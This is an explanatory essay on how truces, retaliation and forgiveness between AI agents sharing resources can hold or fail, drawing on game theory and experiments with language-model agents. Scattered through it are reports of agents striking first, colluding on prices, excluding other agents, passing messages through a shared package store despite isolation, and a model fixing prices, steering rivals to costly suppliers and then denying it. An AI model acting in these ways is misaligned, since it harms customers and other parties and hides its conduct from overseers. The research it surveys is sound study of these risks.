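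Truces backed by mild punishments are much more vulnerable to lockouts. Suppose a striker whose lockout fails only has to do one round of penance. At a δ of 0.9, striking is then worth 29.3 + 20.7q, and the truce fails once q exceeds about 0.034. The penance would have to last ten rounds to bring that limit back to about 0.44. Quick forgiveness can therefore work between agents that can only cancel each other's jobs, but not between agents that can revoke each other's access. An operator can lower q by taking away the power to revoke access, which doesn't require the agents to trust each other more.

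The experiments in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* come close to this situation because any attack ended the game at once, so the victim could not retaliate. The payoffs had the same order as in the base game, and the agents did not know how long the game would last. In 52 of 80 two-agent games, at least one agent attacked, and in 51 of those it did so in the first round. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Claude Sonnet never attacked in these games, and in its reasoning it compared a long run of peaceful rounds with the one-time gain from attacking. Sonnet's argument is right if the other agent will keep the truce, but GPT-5's is safer if the other agent may attack.

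### Why a known end date matters

A truce fails if both sides know which round is the last, because neither can punish the other for striking in that round. Since both will strike then anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. If A and B know that they will meet exactly ten times, they fight from the start, and each ends up with 10 instead of the 30 it could have had.

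Fudenberg and Maskin confirm that constant defection is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, known end. They add that cooperation seems likely in practice when there are many rounds. One explanation is that players are not quite certain what kind of opponent they face.

A truce unravels when the agents know which round will be the last, so a precise deadline threatens it more than a short task does. Ten rounds with a known end cannot support a truce. An interaction with a one-in-three chance of ending after each round lasts only three rounds on average, but it can just support a truce with a single round of penance.

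Powerful language models respond to known deadlines. When agents in the same study were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in an attack, including every game with Sonnet. Sixty of the attacks came in the first round and only one in the last. Some agents wrote out the backward induction before attacking. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, models played a 15-round repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, and cooperated about 89 to 95 per cent of the time throughout.

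Smaller models seem to react differently to deadlines. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters in a game where they could contribute to a common benefit. The largest of these models played differently when it knew the game was finite, but it generally kept contributing its usual amount even in a round it knew was the last. The study concludes that the models recall strategies associated with finite games without working backwards from the end. It also cites evidence that frontier models defect in the last round. If this pattern holds, a truce between more capable agents is more vulnerable to a known deadline.

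Operators could withhold the deadline, but agents may guess one. In a version of the attack game with three agents and no stated end, Sonnet described round ten as a "natural focal point" for a final defection. Agents can also tell when their own work is about to end. If A has one test suite left to run, the next round is A's last, and A may stop holding back even if B still has a week of work to do. B may expect this and strike first.

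Another option is to make something valuable depend on how the last round goes. Suppose that A and B are due to merge their work after round ten, and that the merge succeeds only if both take part. Each agent does best to take part if the other does, and gains nothing by taking part alone, so both taking part and both refusing are equilibria. If a successful merge is worth 4 to each agent and a failed one is worth 0, A can gain 2 by striking in round ten but then loses 4δ when B refuses to merge. If δ is at least 0.5, A will hold, and the backward induction cannot begin. However, B would also lose 4δ by refusing, so it might forgive A and merge, which is the renegotiation problem again.

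### Three or more agents

In a larger group, a single agent can end the truce by breaking it if the others respond by fighting. The truce therefore depends on the agent most likely to break it, which might be the one with the least work left or the best chance of locking out the rest. If each of ten agents had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping a truce for a day, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 60 per cent. Copies of one model are not independent, though. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma they defected at the same moment, so a group of copies may be more likely to keep or break the truce together.

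Adding a third agent also made attacks more common in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. At least one agent attacked in 81.3 per cent of three-agent games, compared with 65 per cent of two-agent games. Of the 65 three-agent games that ended in an attack, 51 involved more than one attacker and 33 involved all three. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in two-agent games without a known deadline, attacked in 30 per cent of its three-agent games. In their written reasoning for three-agent games, the agents put more weight on the danger that another would attack first.

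A general return to fighting also punishes agents that did nothing wrong. The others could punish only the agent that broke the truce, but punishing hurts them too, so they need a reason to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by giving the punishers slightly better terms afterwards. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary separately, so that rewarding the punishers does not also reward the breaker. In one of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, and some outcomes that the two-player theorem would suggest are impossible, however patient the players are. Similarly, AI agents that share a single score, such as the total number of jobs their server completes, cannot punish one member without hurting themselves, although they also have less to gain by striking one another.

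Penance is also harder to arrange in a group. Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend mathematically to three or more players, but they doubt that their definition still fits, because some of the players could make a deal without the rest. If A cancels jobs belonging to both B and C, it might offer to leave its share of the queue to B alone. B would gain from this and might drop its complaint, leaving C with a cancelled job and no ally against A.

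## How do mistakes restart retaliation?

The thresholds so far assume that every strike is deliberate and that both agents see it. On a shared server, a strike may be accidental or go unseen by one of the agents, so a truce can break down even when both want to keep it.

### Two kinds of mistake

An error of action is a strike that nobody intended. A might agree to the truce but forget a script it wrote during the fight, which later cancels one of B's jobs. An error of perception is a fault that one side mistakes for a strike. B's job might crash because of a bug in its own code. Or the two agents together might reach the server's rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts per minute, and B might conclude that A is blocking it. Agents can also fail to recognise a real strike, as when the agents in Anthropic's maths incident mistook one another's attacks for a safeguard.

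Boyd and Mathew (2021), who study cooperation between people, distinguish mistakes by whether the striker knows it struck. If A knows that its script fired, it can accept B's retaliation without striking again, and the retaliation stops. If A doesn't know, it believes it has kept the truce, so B's retaliation looks unprovoked. A forgotten script can therefore cause the same trouble as a misread crash, because in both cases the agents disagree about who struck first.

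### How one error becomes a feud

A player using tit-for-tat holds at first and then copies the other side's last move. The strategy became famous in 1980, when it won a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. No moves misfired in that tournament, but suppose that an intended hold sometimes comes out as a strike, or the reverse. The table shows how two tit-for-tat players get from one round to the next, with A's move and payoff first.

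| This round | Payoffs | Next round, no error | Next round, A misfires | Next round, B misfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 3, 3 | Hold, hold | Strike, hold | Hold, strike |
| Strike, hold | 5, 0 | Hold, strike | Strike, strike | Hold, hold |
| Hold, strike | 0, 5 | Strike, hold | Hold, hold | Strike, strike |
| Strike, strike | 1, 1 | Strike, strike | Hold, strike | Strike, hold |

If both agents are holding fire, one misfire makes them take turns striking until a second misfire, which is as likely to start constant fighting as to restore the truce. Constant fighting also lasts until one of them misfires. In an example from Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*, part of the manual for a software library that runs such tournaments, one misfire starts the alternating strikes, and a second, four rounds later, turns them into constant fighting.

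Each of the four states appears exactly once in every "next round" column. If the agents are equally likely to be in any state this round, they will be equally likely to be in any state next round, however rare the errors are. Misfires can eventually take the agents from any state to any other, so in the long run the agents spend a quarter of their time in each state. Each agent then averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs far worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, describes the same effect as cooperation falling from 100 to 50 per cent.

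A lower error rate only delays the decline. If one move in a hundred is made in error, the expected payoff is about 2.90 in the tenth round and about 2.38 in the hundredth, so agents that meet for only ten rounds will lose little. Misreading a move has the same effect, because a tit-for-tat player that mistakes a hold for a strike will strike in the next round.

### Forgiving some strikes

A player can break these loops by letting some strikes pass. Generous tit-for-tat always answers a hold with a hold, but answers a strike only some of the time. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the payoffs of the base game and have it retaliate against two strikes in three. After an error, the chance of a first retaliation is then 2/3, the chance that this draws a second is 2/3 × 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

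2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2.

If one move in a hundred misfires, two generous players average about 2.97 a round in the long run.

Too much forgiveness would invite deliberate strikes. An agent that strikes once gains 2 in that round. If the other agent retaliates in the next round, the striker gets 0 for holding instead of 3. If the victim forgives a share g of all strikes, a single strike does not pay when

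3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2.

When δ is close to 1, g can be almost 1/3. When δ is 0.9 the limit is about 0.26, and when δ is 2/3 it is zero, so the victim should not forgive at all. Agents that expect to part soon should therefore forgive less. *A new preprint* (2025), which reports on the largest tournament of this kind so far, similarly recommends being quick to retaliate in short matches and generous in noisy ones. Tit-for-tat did not win that tournament, and the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came sixteenth.

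Generosity helps with both kinds of error because the forgiving agent doesn't have to work out why a job failed. But it does badly against an opponent that always strikes. That opponent scores 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of about 2.33 a round, while the generous player averages about 0.67. Molander's conclusion that a player can be generous without risking exploitation holds when the opponent wants the highest score, because a truce would give it 3 a round. An agent that strikes for some other reason, such as an instruction to finish its task no matter what, can still exploit a generous player.

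Generosity can also decline in a population where successful strategies spread. Boyd and Mathew explain that players who forgive everything can replace generous ones, and that strikers can then replace the forgiving players.

A player could also try to tell accidents from deliberate strikes. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) proposes a technique for judging whether an anomaly in the other player's behaviour is deliberate or noise. An agent that has kept the truce for 200 rounds and strikes once has probably made a mistake. An opportunist that knew the other player reasoned this way could strike rarely enough to pass for an unreliable but honest agent.

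### Accepting punishment for one's own error

Contrite tit-for-tat relies on a record of who is in the wrong. An agent loses its good standing if it strikes without provocation, and regains it by holding for one round. An agent in good standing stays in good standing if it strikes one that isn't. If A's script strikes B by mistake and A knows this, A holds in the next round while B strikes, and then both hold again. Each agent earns 5 in one of these two rounds and 0 in the other, instead of 3 in both, so the error lowers each agent's total by only 1.

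This is van Damme's one-round penance applied to accidents as well as deliberate breaches, so it deters deliberate strikes when δ is at least 2/3. A player who always strikes can exploit a contrite player only in the first round, because the contrite player strikes back in every later round.

Contrition fails when the two sides disagree about what happened. Suppose B's job crashes and B blames A. B believes A has lost its good standing, so it strikes. A didn't cause the crash, so it considers the strike unprovoked and retaliates. B then counts this retaliation as A's second offence. They take turns striking, as two tit-for-tat players would, and each is only punishing the other according to its own record.

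Boyd and Mathew's remedy is to have a third party decide what happened. When B thinks A has struck it without justification, it asks an arbitrator whether A really struck. If the arbitrator says yes, A loses its good standing, B strikes once and the truce resumes. If the arbitrator says no, B loses its good standing for making a false complaint and has to accept one strike from A. Even a wrong verdict ends the quarrel, because both agents act on it, whatever they believe.

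The verdicts must still be right often enough to make striking unprofitable, so random verdicts would not work. If errors are rare and each act of cooperation gives the other side three times what the cooperator gives up, the arbitrator has to be right about 75 per cent of the time. The arbitrator never has to punish anyone, so an administrator who only reads logs could do the job.

### Changing course after a bad result

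Another repair, called "win-stay, lose-shift" or Pavlov, doesn't require either agent to assign blame. An agent repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5, and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If A strikes by mistake, it earns 5 and strikes again, while B earns 0 and switches to striking. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to holding. A misread crash leads to the same short exchange, with B striking first.

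Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly, but it does not deter constant striking in the base game. Against a constant striker, a player using this rule alternates between holding and striking, so the striker earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. A truce would bring the same average, but the striker gets the 5 first, so striking is worth more at any δ below 1. An agent using this rule would also keep exploiting one that never retaliates, because its first accidental strike earns 5 and so does every strike after that.

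The table compares the rules. Payoffs are long-run averages in the base game, and the fourth column covers only the case where every error is a misfire and the agent that misfired knows it did.

| Rule | After an error of action | After an error of perception | Average when 1 move in 100 misfires | What a constant striker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Feud until the next error | Feud until the next error | 2.25 | 1 |
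| Generous tit-for-tat | Recovers | Recovers | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Recovers after one retaliation | Feud | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Recovers after one round of mutual strikes | Recovers | 2.95 | 3 |

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the three repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations of competing populations and theory. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even more quickly and without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. However, they studied errors in carrying out a move, the kind that contrition can repair. If agents misread crashes more often than their own scripts misfire, generosity is probably the better choice.

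### How people forgive

People become more forgiving when they know that moves can go wrong by accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main versions, each move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. The computer told players when their own move had been switched but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

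The researchers varied the error rate in the version where cooperation was most valuable. They called players lenient if they kept holding after a partner's first strike, and forgiving if they stopped cooperating after a strike but later returned to holding.

| Chance that a move misfires | Leniency | Forgiveness | Holding in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
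| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Many participants said afterwards that they had attributed the first strike to error. Few used plain tit-for-tat, and the researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three strikes in a row. According to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, another team successfully repeated the study in 2016.

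The researchers also calculated what each strategy would earn against the mix of people in the experiment. In the version closest to the base game, the highest-earning strategy that people used waited for two strikes in a row, then struck twice, and earned 14.7 points per game. Tit-for-tat earned almost as much, probably because the lenient people it met broke the cycles of retaliation. Permanent retaliation after a single strike earned 12.3 points, and constant striking earned 11.3. But constant striking earned the most when cooperation was worth least.

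Leniency was also slightly exploitable. A player who struck in the first round and was lenient from then on would have earned about 1 per cent more than the best strategy that people used. Hardly anyone tried this, but an AI agent trained to maximise its score might well find it. If many agents did, leniency would bring lower scores.

### When punishment draws revenge

A victim can respond to a strike by ceasing to cooperate, or by giving up some of its own payoff to do the other side extra harm. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) compared the two responses by having 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 3/4 chance of another round. Some players could only cooperate or defect, while others could also spend 1 unit to make their partner lose 4.

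Adding this option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of decisions in one version and from 43 to 60 per cent in the other. Average earnings did not rise, because the punishments cancelled out the gains from cooperation. In one game, two players punished each other until their totals were −20 and −14. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in one version none of the five top earners had ever punished. The top earners retaliated by defecting instead. The link between punishing and earning less is a correlation, but the researchers checked whether punishers had met worse partners and found that they earned less because of how they responded to defection.

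The distinction also applies to a shared server. If A cancels B's job, B can cancel one of A's and take its place in the queue. Deleting A's files would take effort and gain B nothing. Based on the evidence from people, B should cancel a job rather than delete files.

Costly punishment is even less useful if its target can retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) studied groups whose members could contribute money to a common project, punish those who gave too little, and take revenge on whoever punished them. People retaliated after about a quarter of the punishments. Cooperative members became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

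An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), contains a more mixed result for people who stayed in the same group of four for all ten rounds. They contributed an average of 8.4 out of 20 units when both punishment and revenge were possible, compared with 3.5 when neither was. But with both possible, contributions had fallen to 2.7 by the last round. In a small comparison group where people could punish but not take revenge, contributions averaged 14.8 and were still 12.5 in the last round.

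In *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020) found that people retaliate against someone who punished them because they attribute bad motives to that person. The agents in Anthropic's turf war did much the same at first.

### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic applies to any two players that follow these rules, whether people or programs. The percentages from the experiments do not carry over in the same way, because they come from people who knew the exact error rate, played games of about eight rounds and took little more than a second over each decision. An agent on a server does not know the exact error rate, and Boyd and Mathew note that nobody has measured how often even people make errors of perception in ordinary life.

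Software errors are also more likely to repeat. The calculations treat each misfire as independent of the last, but a forgotten script can fire in every round until somebody deletes it. If A's script strikes five times in a row, the chance that a generous player forgives all five is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. A player that waits for two consecutive strikes retaliates after the second. Both players therefore respond to an honest agent with a stuck script much as they would to an opportunist.

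A single fault can also hit both agents at once. Suppose the server crashes, killing one of A's jobs and one of B's, and each agent blames the other. Two tit-for-tat players would both strike in the next round and every round after, without the alternating strikes that usually come first. Two contrite players would do the same, because each would believe it was punishing an unprovoked attack. Two generous players would eventually stop. Win-stay, lose-shift would do best here, although it was the least robust repair in Wu and Axelrod's comparison, because both agents would strike once, earn 1 and return to holding.

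Unlike the people in these experiments, agents can check whether a strike was an accident. B can read the server's logs before it responds, and an entry showing that the operating system killed B's job for lack of memory would clear A. Logs may be incomplete, and monitoring software raises false alarms, but even an imperfect check would prevent some feuds.

But B cannot investigate for long, because a slow response lowers δ. If the task has a 20 per cent chance of ending each hour, contrite tit-for-tat deters A only if B responds in less than two hours.

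## Do AI agents retaliate and forgive in the way a truce needs?

A truce without an enforcer needs agents that retaliate firmly enough that none gains by breaking it, and then stop. How a language-model agent responds to a strike depends on its training, its instructions and what it remembers, rather than on a programmed rule such as tit-for-tat or contrition. Researchers can therefore learn how it will respond only by experiment.

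A peaceful record is weak evidence that agents would retaliate and forgive in the way a truce needs. Suppose agents A and B have left each other's jobs alone for a month. Each may be holding back because it expects the other to retaliate, or neither may ever have considered interfering. The logs look the same in both cases, but in the second case an agent that started cancelling the other's jobs would face no retaliation. To tell the cases apart, someone has to make one agent cancel the other's jobs and see how the other responds.

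### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran a test of this kind in a simulated market. Two firms set their prices simultaneously each round. Their combined profit is highest if both charge a high monopoly price, but either can earn more for one round by undercutting the other. If both think only of the current round, they end up at a lower, competitive price. Keeping the price high is therefore like holding, and undercutting is like striking.

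The researchers copied a market while it was running, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so almost any difference had to come from the cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut.

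A firm may match part of a competitor's price cut without meaning to punish anyone. When a competitor lowers its price, the firm's most profitable price for the current round also falls, in this game by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the competitor's cut was unprofitable. To check the test, they ran it on agents they had told to punish, and it detected the punishment.

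Of the nine language models that set prices without such an instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would have matched 37 per cent of it. But its sessions reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight attempts, so there was usually no truce to defend, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. In a second market, where agents traded an asset, no model, including GPT-5.5, punished without being told to.

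What the agents wrote was a poor guide to what they did. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Models that anyone can download did so in up to 16 per cent of theirs, but never retaliated. When the researchers let traders running Qwen3-8B send one message a round, most messages proposed acting together and none contained a threat. The traders did not respond when one of them stopped cooperating.

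The test could miss patient agents because Tran and Yu forced breaches that lasted only one round. They acknowledge that it would not detect an agent that punishes only large or persistent breaches. In the noisy experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three breaches in a row. The test would have classed the people who used those strategies as non-punishers, although they were among the better partners for a truce.

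### An agent that retaliated and then forgave

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also provoked a breach, and the other agent responded almost exactly as a truce requires. Google's Gemini Pro played two firms that each decide how much to produce. The price falls as their combined output rises. Each firm earns 25 a round if both produce 5 units, the competitive amount, and about 28 if both produce 3.75.

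The agents each began with an output of 5. One lowered its output in the second round, the other cut its own as soon as it saw this, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The researchers then took control of one firm and made it produce 5.625, the most profitable output for a cheater. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. In the next round the researchers cut the cheating firm's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75.

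This resembles van Damme's penance, in which the side that broke the truce holds back while its victim gains. The concession cost the cheating firm about 6.3, more than the roughly 3.5 extra it would earn by cheating for one round against a firm that kept to 3.75. But the researchers supplied the concession, and they did not test whether the agent would have forgiven a rival that simply went back to 3.75, or one that didn't know it had done anything wrong.

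The retaliation was also mild. Facing a rival that produces 5.625, a firm that cared only about the current round would produce about 4.7. The agent produced 5, which lowered its profit by about 0.1. Since both agents had started at 5, it may have just gone back to competing, without intending to punish its rival. A truce doesn't need more than that, since in Friedman's version of the theory the only threat is a return to competing as before.

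Instructions may explain part of the result. In a companion game about sharing network capacity, the researchers gave agents a prompt that recommended cooperation and told them to punish a rival that exploited them. They printed a prompt for the production game that lacks this advice, but did not say which kind of prompt they used when they forced the breach. If the agent was following an instruction, the experiment would show that operators can prompt retaliation, but not that agents retaliate without being told to.

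Yao and colleagues also looked at the agents' written reasoning and fitted equations to their moves. Retaliation grew with the size of the breach, shrank when the rival made amends, and disappeared in the final round, when it could no longer influence anything. The agents thus punished for the sake of later rounds, as the theory of repeated games assumes. The equations are better read as a summary of these particular runs, since there were only a few, all with one model, and the forced breach happened only once.

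### Why another study found no retaliation

By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found hardly any sign of retaliation. In one version of its contribution game, each of four agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. People sometimes take revenge for such a punishment, but how much an agent was punished in one round had almost no bearing on how much it punished others in the next. The correlations were between −0.13 and +0.12 across model sizes.

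Several differences could explain this, and the simplest is that the agents did not know whom to retaliate against. According to their prompt, agents who were punished would not learn who had punished them. In the games with two firms, the victim of a price cut always knew who had made it. The printed prompt for the punishment decision also lists what each agent contributed in the current round, but does not mention any punishment from the round before. If the prompts in later rounds also left this out, the agents could not have retaliated even if they were disposed to.

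The kind of retaliation also differed. Agents in the market games could stop cooperating, which is often profitable in itself, while agents in the contribution game had to pay to harm someone. In an experiment by Dreber and colleagues, people who did well relied on withdrawing cooperation and avoided paying to harm others. The largest model in the contribution game, with 32 billion parameters, also showed some sign of withdrawing cooperation when others did. In a separate test, it raised its contribution by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for every extra token that the others were said to have given, about as much as people do. The smallest model in that test raised its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens.

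Some punishments that look like revenge may have had other causes. Three of the mid-sized models tended to punish the agents that had contributed most, and two of them did so in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. The 32-billion-parameter model was more inclined to punish low contributors. Letting agents punish one another lowered contributions in the last round by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised them by about 12 among people.

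The correlations could also be low partly because the software that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number. The study treats this as a minor problem for the correlations, but if these failures happened at random, they would pull the correlations towards zero.

Ability can't be the whole explanation for the difference. The contribution game used Qwen 2.5, a much weaker family of models than Gemini Pro, but gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, did not punish in Tran and Yu's market either. GPT-5.2 did punish, but it also kept memory files and reasoned at length, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the model from that of the files. A smaller model with the same level of reasoning did not punish.

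Forcing a breach shows what an agent does because of it, while a correlation in ordinary play can appear without any retaliation or fail to appear when agents would retaliate. Tran and Yu demonstrated a correlation without retaliation. They told gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current round, and its prices still rose and fell with its rival's previous price, a pattern that an earlier study of pricing agents had taken as evidence of punishment. The correlations from the contribution game are therefore weak evidence that language models don't retaliate, and the single episode with Gemini is stronger evidence that at least one can.

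### What agents learn from the partners they train with

Before language-model agents existed, software had learned to punish rivals without being instructed to. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment with pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation and tried random prices less and less often, a method known as Q-learning. The programs could not communicate, but they settled on high prices. When the researchers forced one to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices.

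This is limited punishment followed by forgiveness, and nobody had programmed either. When Tran and Yu ran their own Q-learners in the same market, one program cheated by cutting its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the cheating lost money. Economists still disagree about how much such prices depend on the threat of punishment and how much on quirks in how the programs learn.

Tran and Yu then asked whether language models learn the same thing. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It played many sessions, and the training made it more likely to repeat choices that had earned more than the average of its group. They varied the partner it trained against, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced one to cut its price by 10 per cent. The table gives results from the first training run with each partner. Profits and the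 gain or loss from the cut are relative to the competitive level.

| Partner in training | Profit with a copy of itself | Share of the cut that the copy follows | What the cut brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A tit-for-tat player | 1.50 | None | A gain of 0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | 1.49 | All of it | A loss of 0.18 |

The agent that trained against tit-for-tat learned that undercutting gets punished. It never had to punish anyone itself, because a tit-for-tat player doesn't undercut first. Two copies of this agent keep their prices high and earn about as much as two copies of the agent that trained against a cheat. A record of prices and profits would not distinguish the pairs, yet in the first pair either agent could cheat and come out ahead. Two agents on a server could be in the same position if each has learned to behave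 well among agents that retaliate.

The third agent became an enforcer by accident. Its training partner undercut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the rounds, and matching that price was profitable in the next round. So it learned to match its rival's last price, which amounts to tit-for-tat. Its enforcement was unreliable. Copies of the agent both kept prices high and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the other copy matched them, and in two runs the copies fell into a price war.

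The agent was also worse at forgiving than at retaliating. Eight rounds after a one-round cut, 77 per cent of the rival's response was still in place. In some pairs, the copies passed the cut back and forth, much as two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating after an error. Because they copied price rises as well as cuts, either could have ended this by raising its price, but nothing in the rule would prompt it to do so.

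A price war well below the competitive price would have deterred the cheating partner for ten rounds. None of the language models learned to wage one unaided, even though it would have been profitable, apparently because they hardly ever tried it. In each of the nine runs, the agent responded to a cheat about 40,000 times but started such a war only 5 to 23 times. Training that rewards the better choices in a group cannot strengthen a choice that is missing from the group. Matching was easier to discover because the agent only had to copy the rival's last price from the prompt. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage the war in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

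When the researchers replaced one in ten of the agents' responses to a cheat with a price war during training, the agents in every run learned to wage one, and then chose it for 30 to 58 per cent of their own responses. In three of the four runs, however, they did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. When paired with copies at a different price, they matched a price cut once instead of starting a war, so cheating remained profitable.

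If these results carry over to other settings, developers could not rely on training agents alongside copies of themselves to teach them to defend a truce. The agents would need partners that break truces, examples of a response that works, and practice in more than one environment. An agent that has learned to respond to undercutting in a market might still do nothing when another agent cancels its jobs. But the models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may explore more widely or generalise better.

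### Peace that nobody tested

In other studies, researchers made no agent cheat and observed whether the agents cooperated. In a pricing game that Anthropic reported, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents without the channel matched each other's prices, which could be a form of enforcement. A seller that copies every price it sees will also copy a cut, which removes most of the gain from making one. But copies of one model with the same costs might also arrive at the same price because they reason alike, and keep it whatever the others do. Anthropic could have distinguished these explanations by making one seller undercut the rest. It did not, so the experiment shows that agents can reach a peaceful outcome without talking,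 but not whether they would defend it.

Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma is no more informative about retaliation, although it ended badly. The agents could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and then all defected in the same round, which ruined their scores. Because they defected together, no agent was retaliating and none was an innocent victim. Someone who saw only the later rounds of mutual defection could easily mistake them for a feud.

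*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) tests a setting closer to the shared server. The researchers gave five coding agents separate programming tasks and private deadlines, and the agents had to negotiate for time to run their programs on a single machine. In each round, the agents declared the slot they wanted and bid credits from a budget. They could also send one another private messages before voting on the order. The researchers told them to treat the bids as the main criterion, and ran up to four tasks in succession.

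Agents running recent models added rules of their own. Some took turns, some gave up a slot in return for a later favour, and some settled ties by a convention that other agents later cited. One agent honoured an old deal to its own disadvantage because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". The researchers used language models to classify the negotiations. By that classification, Claude Opus 5 traded favours over time in 19 per cent of rounds and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in 18 per cent. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and mostly relied on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first.

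The favours and alliances depended on memory, and vanished when the researchers stopped GLM-5.3 from carrying its memory over from one round to the next. Repetition can support a truce only if the agents know they are playing repeatedly, and an agent that forgets each round is in effect playing a series of one-off games.

Even with memory, some arrangements gave way to bidding wars in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this, because writing a report after each task encouraged agents to drop any strategy that had not completed it. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents would punish one that broke a deal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can, for a while, keep promises that require sacrifice, but it provides little evidence about what protects those promises from an opportunist.

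### When the truce is a cartel

Whatever lets two agents keep a tacit truce can also let them collude tacitly on prices, because the payoffs can be the same. If the two agents in the base game are sellers, holding means charging a high price and striking means charging a low one. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 1 in a price war, as in the base game.

When two sellers keep prices high, the harm falls on their customers, whose payoffs are not in the table. Holding instead of striking adds 4 a round to the sellers' combined earnings, but if the high prices cost customers 5, everyone taken together is worse off by 1. When two agents stop cancelling each other's jobs, they gain the same 4 and nobody else loses anything. An agent trained only on its own payoffs cannot learn to distinguish the two cases.

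The same habit can be helpful in one setting and harmful in another. Taking turns is a sensible way for two agents to share a server, but two bidders that take turns winning an auction are rigging it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the standing arrangements between their agents resembled bid rigging. In 2 to 6 per cent of rounds, three of the stronger models also formed alliances that kept other agents out of a slot, which disadvantaged whoever those agents were working for. The same researchers cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

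The objection is right that the two abilities are the same, but that doesn't mean agents should lack them. Agents that cannot hold back or retaliate would be left with turf wars or exploitation. Developers need an agent that uses the ability only when the resulting peace doesn't harm outsiders. Tran and Yu found that a learned price war stayed close to the situations where the agent had practised it, which offers some hope that restraint learned on servers won't automatically spread to markets. The evidence from agents that run competing businesses is less encouraging.

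In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, each agent runs its own vending machine at a shared location and tries to make as much money as possible over a simulated year. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

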